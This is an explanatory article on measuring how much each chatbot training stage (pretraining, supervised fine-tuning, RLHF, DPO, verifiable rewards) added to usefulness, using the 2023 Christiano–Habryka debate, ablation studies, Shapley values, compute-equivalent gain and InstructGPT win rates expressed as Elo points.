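# Which measurements can show what each training stage added to chatbots' usefulness

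## The training stages of a chatbot and the dispute over which one made it useful

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT is a large language model, a program that generates text piece by piece. Developers train it in stages, first on enormous amounts of text, which it learns to predict, then on example answers, and then on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. Each stage changes what the chatbot does and has its own costs, so both developers and critics of the industry have wanted to know how much each stage contributed to a chatbot's usefulness. In early 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, well-informed people gave very different answers.

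### One prompt through the stages

Take a home baker who types: "My sourdough came out dense. What went wrong?"

The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the model text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a piece of a word) that came next. Formally, the training minimises the average of −ln p(next token | preceding tokens), which doesn't refer to questions or answers. Scale is the number of parameters and the amount of data and compute used in this stage. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, about 60 percent of them from a web crawl, according to *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), an essay that traces the abilities of OpenAI's models to their training.

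Pretraining produces a base model. Given the baker's question, it writes whatever might plausibly follow that text on the web. That could be a good answer, but it could as easily be another baker's complaint or more questions from the same help page. The model may well have learned what there is to know about dense bread, but to get an answer, the baker might first have to type two or three sample questions with their answers, so that an answer becomes the most likely continuation.

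Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removes the need for that trick. People write good answers to many prompts, and the model trains on those answers with the same formula as before. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, starting from GPT-3. Hired labellers wrote the demonstrations, some for prompts they made up and some for prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models. The baker who asks an SFT model about the loaf gets an answer in roughly the style of the demonstrations. SFT uses much less data and compute than pretraining. The essay puts OpenAI's instruction data at about 77,000 examples, and it cites a Google model, Flan-PaLM, whose instruction tuning took 0.4 percent of the compute of its pretraining.

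Preference training starts from the SFT model and asks people to compare answers where SFT asked them to write some. Suppose the model produces two replies to the baker. Reply A says that the dough probably needed a longer rise and explains how to tell. Reply B blames the flour. A rater picks A. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many such choices and train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the scores reproduce the choices:

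P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that A wins about 73 percent of the time. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In most early RLHF that algorithm was PPO, proximal policy optimization, which limits how far the model can move in any one update. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, so that training maximises, on average over the model's answers y,

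r(y) − β · ln( p(y) / p_SFT(y) )

where p(y) is the probability of the answer under the model in training and β sets how much drift costs. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was after SFT pays about 2.3β. Without the penalty the model could wander off to strange text that happens to score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), published in May 2023, does not use a separate reward model. The formula above has a known best solution, in which p(y) is proportional to p_SFT(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Solving for the score gives r(y) = β · ln(p(y)/p_SFT(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to one prompt. The rater's choice depends only on the difference between two scores, so the constant drops out, and developers can replace the reward model's scores with values computed from the chatbot's own probabilities. Training then directly raises the probability of reply A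 relative to reply B.

More recently, developers have added a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the training rewards those that pass, such as a correct sum or code that passes its tests. The question about the dense loaf doesn't suit this stage, because no program can determine what went wrong in somebody's kitchen. But if the baker asks how much water 500 grams of flour needs at 70 percent hydration, a program can check the reply against the correct answer of 350 grams. In preference training, a fluent, confident, wrong answer can get a high score because the reward model's scores come from people's taste, whereas the checker gives it no reward. The argument of 2023 predates this stage, so it concerns only the earlier ones.

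### The argument under Christiano's post

Paul Christiano led OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback and left the company at the start of 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on 25 January 2023 on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss the risks of AI. Critics had charged that RLHF made AI products more profitable and so hastened dangerous systems. Christiano (2023) answered that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation learning, which here means SFT, worked nearly as well. The estimate suited him because the less RLHF added, the less its inventors had to answer for, while his critics' charge was stronger if RLHF added a lot.

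Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied in the comments that he was very confused by this, so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and therefore accounted for most of that success. He guessed that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and later in the thread he attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

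Christiano disagreed about nearly every step. He thought the gain from OpenAI's supervised model text-davinci-002 to its RLHF successor text-davinci-003 was real but modest, and mentioned head-to-head comparisons that had found the same. He gave more weight to other explanations. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with end users, while its earlier models served developers, and had made it easy for anyone to try. The public had also missed how good GPT-3 already was, and how much OpenAI had improved on it since. He expected any large differences in capability to come mostly from improvements unrelated to RLHF. He wrote that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

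Habryka thought that last claim was the likely crux. He argued that RLHF lets developers train a model toward many more kinds of target. Good example dialogues, he said, would have been very laborious to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over things like controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations, if anything, allow finer control than ratings do. He agreed that supervised fine-tuning is worse, but argued that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5, the generation OpenAI used for ChatGPT.

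Part of the dispute was about money, and it was resolved. Habryka explained that he was counting 200 to 500 billion dollars of AI investment in 2023, and Christiano said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 percent to a total of that size. They still disagreed about RLHF's share, largely because they used different comparisons. In his opening claim, Habryka compared ChatGPT with GPT-3, while Christiano compared it with a chatbot that OpenAI never built, which would have had the same newer base model and chat window but been trained on supervised dialogues instead of RLHF. RLHF could account for a great deal of the difference in the first comparison and very little in the second. Habryka also argued using Christiano's comparison, and in February he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, "Sydney", as a likely example of a product without RLHF.

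Another comment in the thread of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* shows why the stages' shares of credit need not add up to 100%. If two founders start a company that neither could have started alone, and each is credited with the difference they made, the total is twice the company's value. Similarly, if a chatbot needs both a strong base model and some tuning to be of any use, the stages' shares can total more than 100%, so "at least half for RLHF" is compatible with more than half for pretraining.

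Others in the thread doubted that training was the main reason for the excitement about ChatGPT. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, attributed it to the free and convenient chat interface. She guessed that a journalist or an investor would have been about as impressed by a model built with imitation and clever prompting. Matthew Barnett, who also works on forecasting, disagreed from experience. He had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and got unimpressive results, but on the day of ChatGPT's release he quickly felt that it was better at dialogue. Another participant found ChatGPT about as good as text-davinci-003, and more annoying. These are individual users' impressions, based on their own prompts.

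### Why OpenAI's released models do not settle it

*How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* reconstructs the lineage of OpenAI's models from the company's documents and the models' behaviour. That lineage makes it hard to treat the gap between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 as the contribution of RLHF, even though OpenAI made the former with supervised tuning and the latter with PPO.

| Model | Release | Starting point | Further training |
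|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (GPT-3) | 2020 | none | none |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | a newer model trained on text and code, probably not GPT-3 | unclear, possibly some instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | code-davinci-002 | SFT on demonstrations and on model answers that annotators chose |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | code-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | code-davinci-002 | RLHF on dialogue |

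OpenAI tuned the "supervised" model, text-davinci-002, on demonstrations and on those of the model's own answers that human reviewers had rated highest, so people's judgments had already shaped it. Commenters under Christiano's post disagreed over whether this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning. One said it is, since a model that writes answers, has them rated, and imitates the best ones moves towards high ratings. Another objected that if all sufficiently good answers are treated alike, the model never learns to do better than a typical one of them. Either way, a small gap between the two models would show that PPO added little to a model already shaped by some human preferences, not that preferences add little to demonstrations alone.

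Text-davinci-003's abilities are also hard to attribute to PPO alone. One commenter noted that PPO came after supervised training on demonstrations, and possibly after training on highly rated answers as well. OpenAI's documentation stated that the company generally used the best datasets it had at the time of each training run, so two models made by the same method might still differ in their data. The company could also have made some unrelated improvement. The essay traces the model's recovered ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt to ordinary text prediction, the method used in pretraining, which OpenAI seems to have mixed into the reinforcement learning.

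Using GPT-3 as the baseline makes the comparison harder, because it differs from the later models in more than tuning. Its training data end in 2019, while those of code-davinci-002 end in 2021. It could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, and the essay gives 8,192 for code-davinci-002. It also lacked the training on code that the essay tentatively credits for the later models' ability to reason step by step. These differences contradict Habryka's premise that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A developer in the thread who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a big step at text-davinci-002 and found the next one much less clear. That big step cannot easily be credited to SFT, because it combined a new base model with supervised tuning.

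ChatGPT then added a chat window, free access and training on dialogue. Several people noticed that it kept track of a conversation better than its predecessors, and one of them cited an experiment suggesting that it, too, could take in 8,192 tokens. If so, some of the improvement users felt in conversation may have come from how much text the model could read at once.

The essay nonetheless credits most of the new behaviour after text-davinci-002 to RLHF, including longer answers, more balanced ones, and refusals of improper questions, because RLHF was the most prominent difference. That is a reasonable guess about style, but the essay acknowledges serious caveats. There were few strict comparisons at the time, and researchers could not test ChatGPT through OpenAI's programming interface. The essay also holds that RLHF only "unlocks" abilities that pretraining put there, because the tuning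 data are so small. The size of the data is good evidence about where knowledge of bread came from but poor evidence about usefulness, since a baker cannot use knowledge that a plain question fails to bring up.

### Four yardsticks

The people in the thread also meant different things by a better chatbot, and researchers have measured at least four.

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another language model, prefers one model's answer to another's. An academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known correct answers, scored by the share the model gets right. Task success is whether the user or the model's output reaches a result that someone can check. Usage is how many people use a product, and retention is how many of them come back after a given time.

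Suppose a baker asks about a bad loaf. The SFT model says in two sentences to let the dough rise longer, and the preference-trained model gives a page with five possible causes under headings. A judge may well prefer the page, which would raise the preference-trained model's win rate. A benchmark would not show the difference, because it contains no question about this loaf and both models may know equally well which gas makes dough rise. Task success depends on whether the next loaf turns out better, so the two-sentence answer would succeed if the dough needed more time and fail if the starter was dead. Retention depends on whether the baker opens the app again next week, which could happen because the answer worked or because the app was free and already on the phone.

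Different measurements can rank the same models in opposite orders. The essay reports that code-davinci-002 beat its tuned descendants on many benchmarks, but the public took up ChatGPT. A commenter in the thread made the same point about text-davinci-003, writing that a slight lead in accuracy on tame test questions may reveal little about a model's value to a company once hostile users have access to it. Another participant wrote that he generates five answers and keeps the best, so the worst one hardly matters to him. The worst answer does matter to a company that has to account to the press for every reply.

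## What it takes to credit a gain to one stage

The percentage in a claim such as "preference training gave 30 percent of the improvement" is undefined until someone chooses the metric, the comparison model and the order in which to count the stages. The dispute over ChatGPT depended on the metric and the comparison model. Order matters too, because a stage that does little for a raw model may greatly improve one that has already had some tuning.

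To separate the effects of two training stages, experimenters need four models: one with neither stage, one with each stage alone, and one with both. OpenAI never released such a set for ChatGPT, but researchers have published one for a narrower kind of model.

### Four models for two stages

Fisher-R1 carries out statistical tests rather than chatting. Given a research question and a dataset, it chooses a method, writes and runs the code, and reports a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. It also gives a verdict on whether the evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption of no effect. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 425 tasks from published research and teaching material, 203 easier and 222 harder. Under their strict criterion, an answer is correct only if the verdict is right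 and the p-value is close to that of the reference analysis.

The researchers started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open programming model with 7 billion parameters. For SFT, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic, worked through synthetic tasks, and the researchers kept the 3,851 analyses that passed automatic checks. For reinforcement learning, a program scored each attempt. How close the p-value was to the correct one made up 90 percent of the score and the verdict 10 percent, and an attempt without runnable code or a readable final answer got zero. Because this task reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences, the results don't estimate how much RLHF adds, though the accounting would be the same.

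The starting model got 36.3 percent of the easier tasks strictly right with one try at each. SFT alone lowered that to 30.2 percent, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 44.4 percent, and the two together raised it to 65.7 percent.

SFT alone lowers the starting model's score by 6.1 points, but using both stages scores 21.3 points higher than using reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning adds 8.1 points without SFT and 35.5 with it. If we credit each stage with what would be lost without it, the credits add up to 56.8 points, although the total gain was 29.4, as in the example of the two founders. If we credit each stage only with what it does alone, the credits add up to 2.0 points, and the other 27.4 belong to neither stage.

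Those 27.4 points appear only when both stages are present, probably because malformed attempts score zero. A model that rarely completes an analysis gives reinforcement learning little to reward, and the demonstrations taught a complete workflow. In one traced run, the starting model failed for operational reasons on 43.5 percent of all 425 tasks, compared with 8.5 percent for the finished model.

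The −6.1 is much less certain than the 27.4. Over three attempts at the tasks, the starting model's score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points and the SFT model's 4.6, so SFT alone may not have lowered the score.

### Averaging over the orders

Game theorists have a standard way to settle accounts of this kind. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, credits each participant with the difference it makes on joining, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. Write v for the score of a model with a given set of stages, and RL for reinforcement learning. With two stages there are two orders, and the shares are

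SFT: ½ · [v(SFT) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(RL)] = ½ · (−6.1) + ½ · 21.3 = 7.6

RL: ½ · [v(RL) − v(neither)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(SFT)] = ½ · 8.1 + ½ · 35.5 = 21.8

The shares add up to the whole gain of 29.4, as Shapley values always do. By this measure, SFT accounts for 26 percent of the improvement and reinforcement learning for 74 percent.

Those percentages are for one metric. The table below applies the same formula to other scores that Miao and colleagues report for the same four models. A "three tries" score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

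| Metric | Start | SFT alone | RL alone | Both | SFT's share | RL's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks, strict, one try | 36.3 | 30.2 | 44.4 | 65.7 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
| Easier tasks, strict, three tries | 54.7 | 59.6 | 48.2 | 74.9 | 15.8 | 4.4 |
| Easier tasks, verdict only, one try | 61.4 | 51.6 | 81.6 | 87.0 | −2.2 | 27.8 |
| Harder tasks, strict, three tries | 25.2 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 44.1 | 9.4 | 9.5 |

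SFT's share of the gain is 26 percent in the first row, 78 percent in the second, slightly negative in the third and half in the fourth. Miao and colleagues attribute the difference between one try and three to SFT making the model try a wider variety of analyses, so a correct one turns up more often among three tries but no more reliably on the first. Which row matters depends on whether the user can recognise a correct analysis among three drafts or has to trust the first answer.

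The shares also depend on the comparison model. All these sums start from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and treat it as given. They could instead start from an untrained network, which would presumably score about zero with or without the later stages, and count making Qwen2.5-Coder-7B as a stage. The three stages then have six possible orders, and the averages for the first row become 46.4 points for the starting model, 6.1 for SFT and 13.2 for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gets 8.6 points less credit than before, although the trained models are the same.

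The Shapley value is a reasonable convention for dividing a total, but it gives equal weight to every order of the stages, including orders that no developer would choose. With three tuning stages on one base model, it also requires experimenters to train and test all eight combinations.

### When the training order changes the model

The word "both" is unambiguous only if the order of the stages doesn't affect the score. Miao and colleagues always ran SFT before reinforcement learning, so the +21.3 compares a model that had both stages with one that had only reinforcement learning. Nobody measured what SFT would do to a model that had already finished reinforcement learning. If that model scored differently from Fisher-R1, "both" would have two scores, and the formula would need a fifth model.

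Each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so a single sequence of stages cannot separate a stage's own effect from effects the model inherited. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained each of three base models in five ways: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both, in either order. GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

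The study measured opinions, not usefulness. The training data were survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers, and the researchers varied the mixture from only one group's answers to only the other's. On questions that the training data covered, the models' answers were more one-sided than the data. This exaggeration was smallest in models whose training ended with GRPO, and smallest of all with DPO followed by GRPO. It was strong with GRPO followed by DPO.

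Reversing DPO and GRPO also changed which method saw the lopsided data, because the researchers normally used a balanced mixture for every stage except the last. The better comparison is between SFT–GRPO and SFT–DPO–GRPO, which both ended with GRPO on the same lopsided mixture. The path with DPO in the middle exaggerated less. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model very confident, so its sampled answers resemble one another and GRPO finds few differences to reinforce. If so, some of what looks like an effect of GRPO is an effect of DPO.

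SFT came first on every path because the models had to learn to reply with an option number before any other stage, or the test itself, could work. The study therefore did not test SFT in any other position.

### Scores taken between the stages

Developers could avoid training extra models if the score after each stage showed how much that stage contributed to the final product. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether it does in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and testing them on seven sets of maths problems.

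High scores after SFT did not reliably predict high scores after reinforcement learning. In one experiment with Meta's open 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained 43 percent of the variation in the final score. With Mistral-NeMo, the score after SFT kept rising through four passes over the same demonstrations, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. SFT substantially raised Qwen3's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its final score, so whether SFT appears to have helped depends on which score is used.

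When Kang and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data and the number of passes, whether the model found a correct answer in any of 64 tries predicted the final rankings better than its one-try score after SFT. Rankings by the 64-try measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the final rankings for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.75 and 0.78 for the one-try score. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce a correct answer that the model sometimes produces, so an earlier stage can help by making rare correct answers more common, even if the average answer gets no better. Fisher-R1 is consistent with this explanation, since SFT lowered its one-try score but raised its three-try score, and then made reinforcement learning far more effective.

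The experiments covered mathematics with checkable answers, and Kang and colleagues left DPO for later work. It is an open question whether an SFT score predicts the result of preference training any better.

The starting model also influences what a stage can contribute. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared eighteen tuning runs on two 1.5-billion-parameter starting models. Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same rarely solved maths problems, but the correlation between the two starting models was only 0.25. A stage's share of the gain on one model is therefore weak evidence about its share on another, even when both go through the same kind of training.

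### Credit over the best substitute

The shares so far describe what a stage added to a given model. A developer deciding how to spend a budget, or a critic judging what difference an invention made, needs to know how much the stage added over the best alternative at the same cost. Christiano was estimating this when he compared RLHF with supervised dialogues. The alternative could also be more demonstrations or a better prompt.

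Miao and colleagues compared Fisher-R1 with two substitutes on the same starting models. One substitute was supervised training on an existing set of statistics questions, and the other was giving the model relevant software documentation to read. For the 14-billion-parameter version, one-try accuracy on the easier tasks was 41.4 percent at the start, 38.9 with the supervised training, 46.6 with the documentation and 64.2 for Fisher-R1. Fisher-R1's two stages together added 22.8 points to the starting model's accuracy and beat the better substitute by 17.6. The methods did not use equal amounts of training, though. Looking up documentation requires hardly any, and no baseline replaced the reinforcement learning with an equal amount of training on more demonstrations.

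Stages are easier to compare at equal compute in a small domain such as chess, where researchers can repeat the whole pipeline many times. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written in chess moves, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles with known solutions. They asked how to split a given total of compute between longer pretraining and reinforcement learning.

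For a model of 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to give reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at large ones. The results also depended on how many tries the models had at each chess puzzle. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles that models solved on one try. With 16 tries, the larger models gained almost nothing from it and sometimes got slightly worse, and extra pretraining often helped more. Chess puzzles are very different from conversation, but a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text also improved faster under reinforcement learning after longer pretraining.

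### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain measures other improvements by the increase in pretraining compute that would have the same effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as follows. Researchers train a model with compute C and measure its score p. They add the stage and measure the new score p*. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model without the stage would need to reach p*. The gain is C′/C, so a value of 5 means that the stage raised this score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have.

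C′ usually comes from a fitted curve, because nobody trains the larger model. In one case from Davidson and colleagues, roughly 200 times more compute had raised a maths score by 20 points, and a new technique raised it by 8. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the technique is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times, the compute. If the 200-fold increase had raised the score by only 10 points, the same technique would have been equivalent to 200^(8/10), or about 69 times, the compute. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore mean that the stage is powerful or that pretraining does little for that test, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. Their curve gave a gain of 1,700 for fine-tuning a Google model on scientific papers, and they judged some of these estimates implausibly high.

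The paper's estimates for InstructGPT show how much the gain from one tuning procedure can vary with what is measured. SFT and RLHF together took about 0.3 percent of the pretraining compute. Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 3,900 for following instructions, as judged by human raters. They put it above 130 on three language benchmarks, where a small tuned model had beaten a base model over 100 times its size, and reported no gain on many other benchmarks.

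The figure of 3,900 deserves caution. It multiplies a factor of 30 for SFT by 130 for RLHF, but a footnote to the same estimate multiplies 4 by 130 to get 520. The paper also calls the metric overly optimistic, because it measures raters' approval, which RLHF trains a model to win. Part of the gain over plain GPT-3 was available without any training, because a better prompt improved raters' judgments more than making the model 130 times larger did. The factor of 30 for SFT is the gain that remained after using that prompt, so it comes closer to measuring what SFT added beyond what prompting could achieve.

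Besides training compute, a technique can require human labor or more compute for each answer. One technique in the survey used about 0.001 percent of pretraining compute but required people to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which at five seconds a step is more than 1,100 hours of work. Asking a model to think step by step needs no training but can multiply the compute for each answer by ten.

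Two later papers raise problems with measuring gains in equivalent compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper on pretraining methods, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale, so a single multiplier holds only at one stated amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares official base models with the best tuned models at each level of pretraining compute. The best tuned scores rise consistently with compute, but the scores of base models from different families often don't. If a base model with more compute can score lower than one with less, there is no single amount of pretraining that would match a tuned model, and an estimate has to stay within one family.

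Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, took that approach in August 2025. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before it answers, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The gain was about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Across the model pairs and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

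These numbers combine the effect of training with the effect of longer thinking, since reasoning models do better partly because they write far more before answering. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the institute attributed the gain about equally to the two. The institute also had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most benchmarks consist of closed questions with checkable answers, on which reasoning models do best. OpenAI reportedly found little difference between o1-preview and GPT-4o in personal writing and editing, so the compute-equivalent gain there would be close to 1.

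## Human preference tests between models from different stages

Most chatbot requests, such as for an email or baking advice, have no single correct answer. To measure what a training stage added on these requests, researchers ask people to compare responses from a model that went through the stage with responses from one that didn't, then compute the win rate, which is how often people prefer the first model's response. The best-known test of this kind is OpenAI's 2022 evaluation of InstructGPT.

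### The InstructGPT experiment

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how well candidates spotted sensitive text and how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. The same contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT, ranked answers to train the reward model, and judged the finished models.

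Customers had typed the test prompts into a trial page for OpenAI's models. Among the customer prompts that the contractors sorted by type, 46 percent asked for new text, such as a story, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent asked for ideas. The researchers divided the prompts by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training data and the test.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) compared four kinds of model at 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters: plain GPT-3, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (worked examples placed before the customer's request), the SFT model, and models that had gone through RLHF with PPO. Contractors liked the PPO models best, followed by SFT, prompted GPT-3 and plain GPT-3. The version that OpenAI called InstructGPT also mixed some ordinary text prediction into the PPO training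 to limit losses on academic benchmarks, and this made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size in 85 ± 3 percent of comparisons, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4 percent. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the few-shot prompt, so by this measure tuning outweighed a more than hundredfold difference in size.

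Tuning also took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a day. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, or 0.13 percent and 1.6 percent of the pretraining figure. The total of 1.8 percent is small, but it is about six times the share that Davidson and colleagues assumed in their estimate of InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain. These figures exclude the work of the contractors, who supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 training prompts and ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts.

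The contractors may have favored InstructGPT because it was trained on their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Agreement between individual raters was moderate, at about 73 percent for pairs of training contractors and about 77 percent for pairs in the new group. Most comparisons had only one rater.

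The last step is harder to credit to PPO, because the SFT model that the contractors judged was not the one PPO started from. Ouyang and colleagues trained the judged model for sixteen passes over the demonstrations. They trained PPO's starting model for two passes, mixing in a tenth as much pretraining text as demonstration text. PPO's results did not seem sensitive to these choices, so the difference may be minor.

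The difference in prompts could matter more. Customers supplied only 11 percent of the SFT training prompts, and contractors wrote the rest, but all the prompts used for PPO and for the test came from customers. Some of PPO's lead may therefore come from training on the kind of prompt used in the test. To separate this effect from that of PPO itself, OpenAI would have needed an SFT model trained on demonstrations for the same customer prompts, with the same amount of labour. That model would have been close to the chatbot that Christiano imagined in his dispute with Habryka.

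### From win rates to Elo points

A win rate describes one pair of models. To compare several stages, researchers usually put all the models on one scale with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 · log10(s). The formula then becomes

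P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and, if w is A's win rate against B, the gap between them is

R_A − R_B = 400 · log10( w / (1 − w) )

A reward model uses the same equation as Elo ratings, but in different units. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses both units and converts one point of reward-model score into about 174 Elo points.

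The table applies the conversion to the win rates of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The last column comes from the margins Ouyang and colleagues report. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each to have more models to compare.

| InstructGPT against | Win rate | Lead in Elo points | Range |
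|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 301 | 263–346 |
| GPT-3 with few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | 156 | 123–191 |
| SFT model | 73.4 ± 2% | 176 | 159–195 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% | 220 | 182–263 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% | 230 | 191–275 |

InstructGPT led plain GPT-3 by 301 points and prompted GPT-3 by 156, so the prompt closed nearly half of the gap, about 145 points. Two of the researchers spent only an hour each looking for good prompts and submitted their best two, and the team kept the one whose answers the reward model scored highest. A longer search might have closed more of the gap.

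### Whether one scale fits

The subtraction assumes that each model has one strength, which is the same against every opponent. If that is true, prompted GPT-3 would beat plain GPT-3 in about 70 percent of comparisons, and the gaps between neighbouring stages would add up to the gap between the first and the last.

The comparison with the SFT model casts doubt on this. Ouyang and colleagues report the 73.4 percent as a win rate against "our baseline", which they identify in their description of the method as the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. That win rate gives InstructGPT a 176-point lead over the SFT model, larger than its lead over prompted GPT-3. On a single scale, the SFT model would therefore stand some 20 points below prompted GPT-3, although the contractors ranked it above. The margins of error are wide enough for chance to explain the mismatch.

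Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the predicted and measured win rates for InstructGPT against the FLAN and T0 models. The FLAN model won 29.8 ± 2 percent of comparisons against the SFT model, which puts it 149 Elo points below SFT. InstructGPT is 176 points above SFT, so it should beat the FLAN model 87 percent of the time, but it won 78 percent of their direct comparisons. The T0 model won 26.8 ± 2 percent against SFT, which predicts an 88 percent win rate for InstructGPT, compared with a measured 79 percent. Even if InstructGPT's and the other model's win rates against SFT were both off by their full margins in the direction that narrows the gap, the predictions would be 84 percent for FLAN and 86 percent for T0, still above the ranges of the direct measurements.

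A mixture of easy and hard prompts could produce this pattern. Suppose three models do equally well on half of all prompts, so raters choose between them at random, and on the other half each model beats the next one down nine times in ten. Each step up then wins 70 percent of comparisons overall, and the formula predicts 84 percent for two steps together. The actual figure would be 74 percent, because raters would still choose at random on half of the prompts. Differences in how the researchers counted ties, or in which prompts each pair of models answered, could also have contributed.

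If the gains measured one stage at a time add up to more than the gain measured across all the stages, a stage's share of the total depends on which pairs of models the raters compared. An Elo figure for a stage, including the 146 points for the prompt, is therefore a rough summary of particular comparisons.

### Tests at other laboratories

Bai and colleagues ran RLHF without first doing SFT on demonstrations. They started with models of up to 52 billion parameters and used context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if its input always began with a prompt of helpful, honest and harmless dialogue. They describe this as much more like simple prompting than supervised training, so their results indicate what RLHF adds to a prompted model, but not how much of that SFT could have added.

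Crowdworkers, people paid for small online tasks, chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the RLHF models to the prompted ones. The gap in Elo scores between the two kinds of model was roughly the same across model sizes, so RLHF added about as much to large models as to small ones.

The crowdworkers liked an "online" version best, which the team built by updating its models roughly every week and collecting fresh comparisons of their answers. The online model also had about 20 percent more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled test. They trained two models with the same settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set contained only answers from the early prompted model, and the other drew equally on that model and two later groups of models. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.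 Because the two runs differed only in their data, this gain can be credited to the source of the preference data. InstructGPT's comparisons don't allow such a specific attribution.

Elo scores from such studies can't be compared directly with those from other studies. Bai and colleagues found that the scores of Anthropic's prompted models were closer together than in the group's earlier work. They attribute this mainly to a change in how the models sampled words, and perhaps also to different crowdworkers or to crowdworkers having grown used to better answers.

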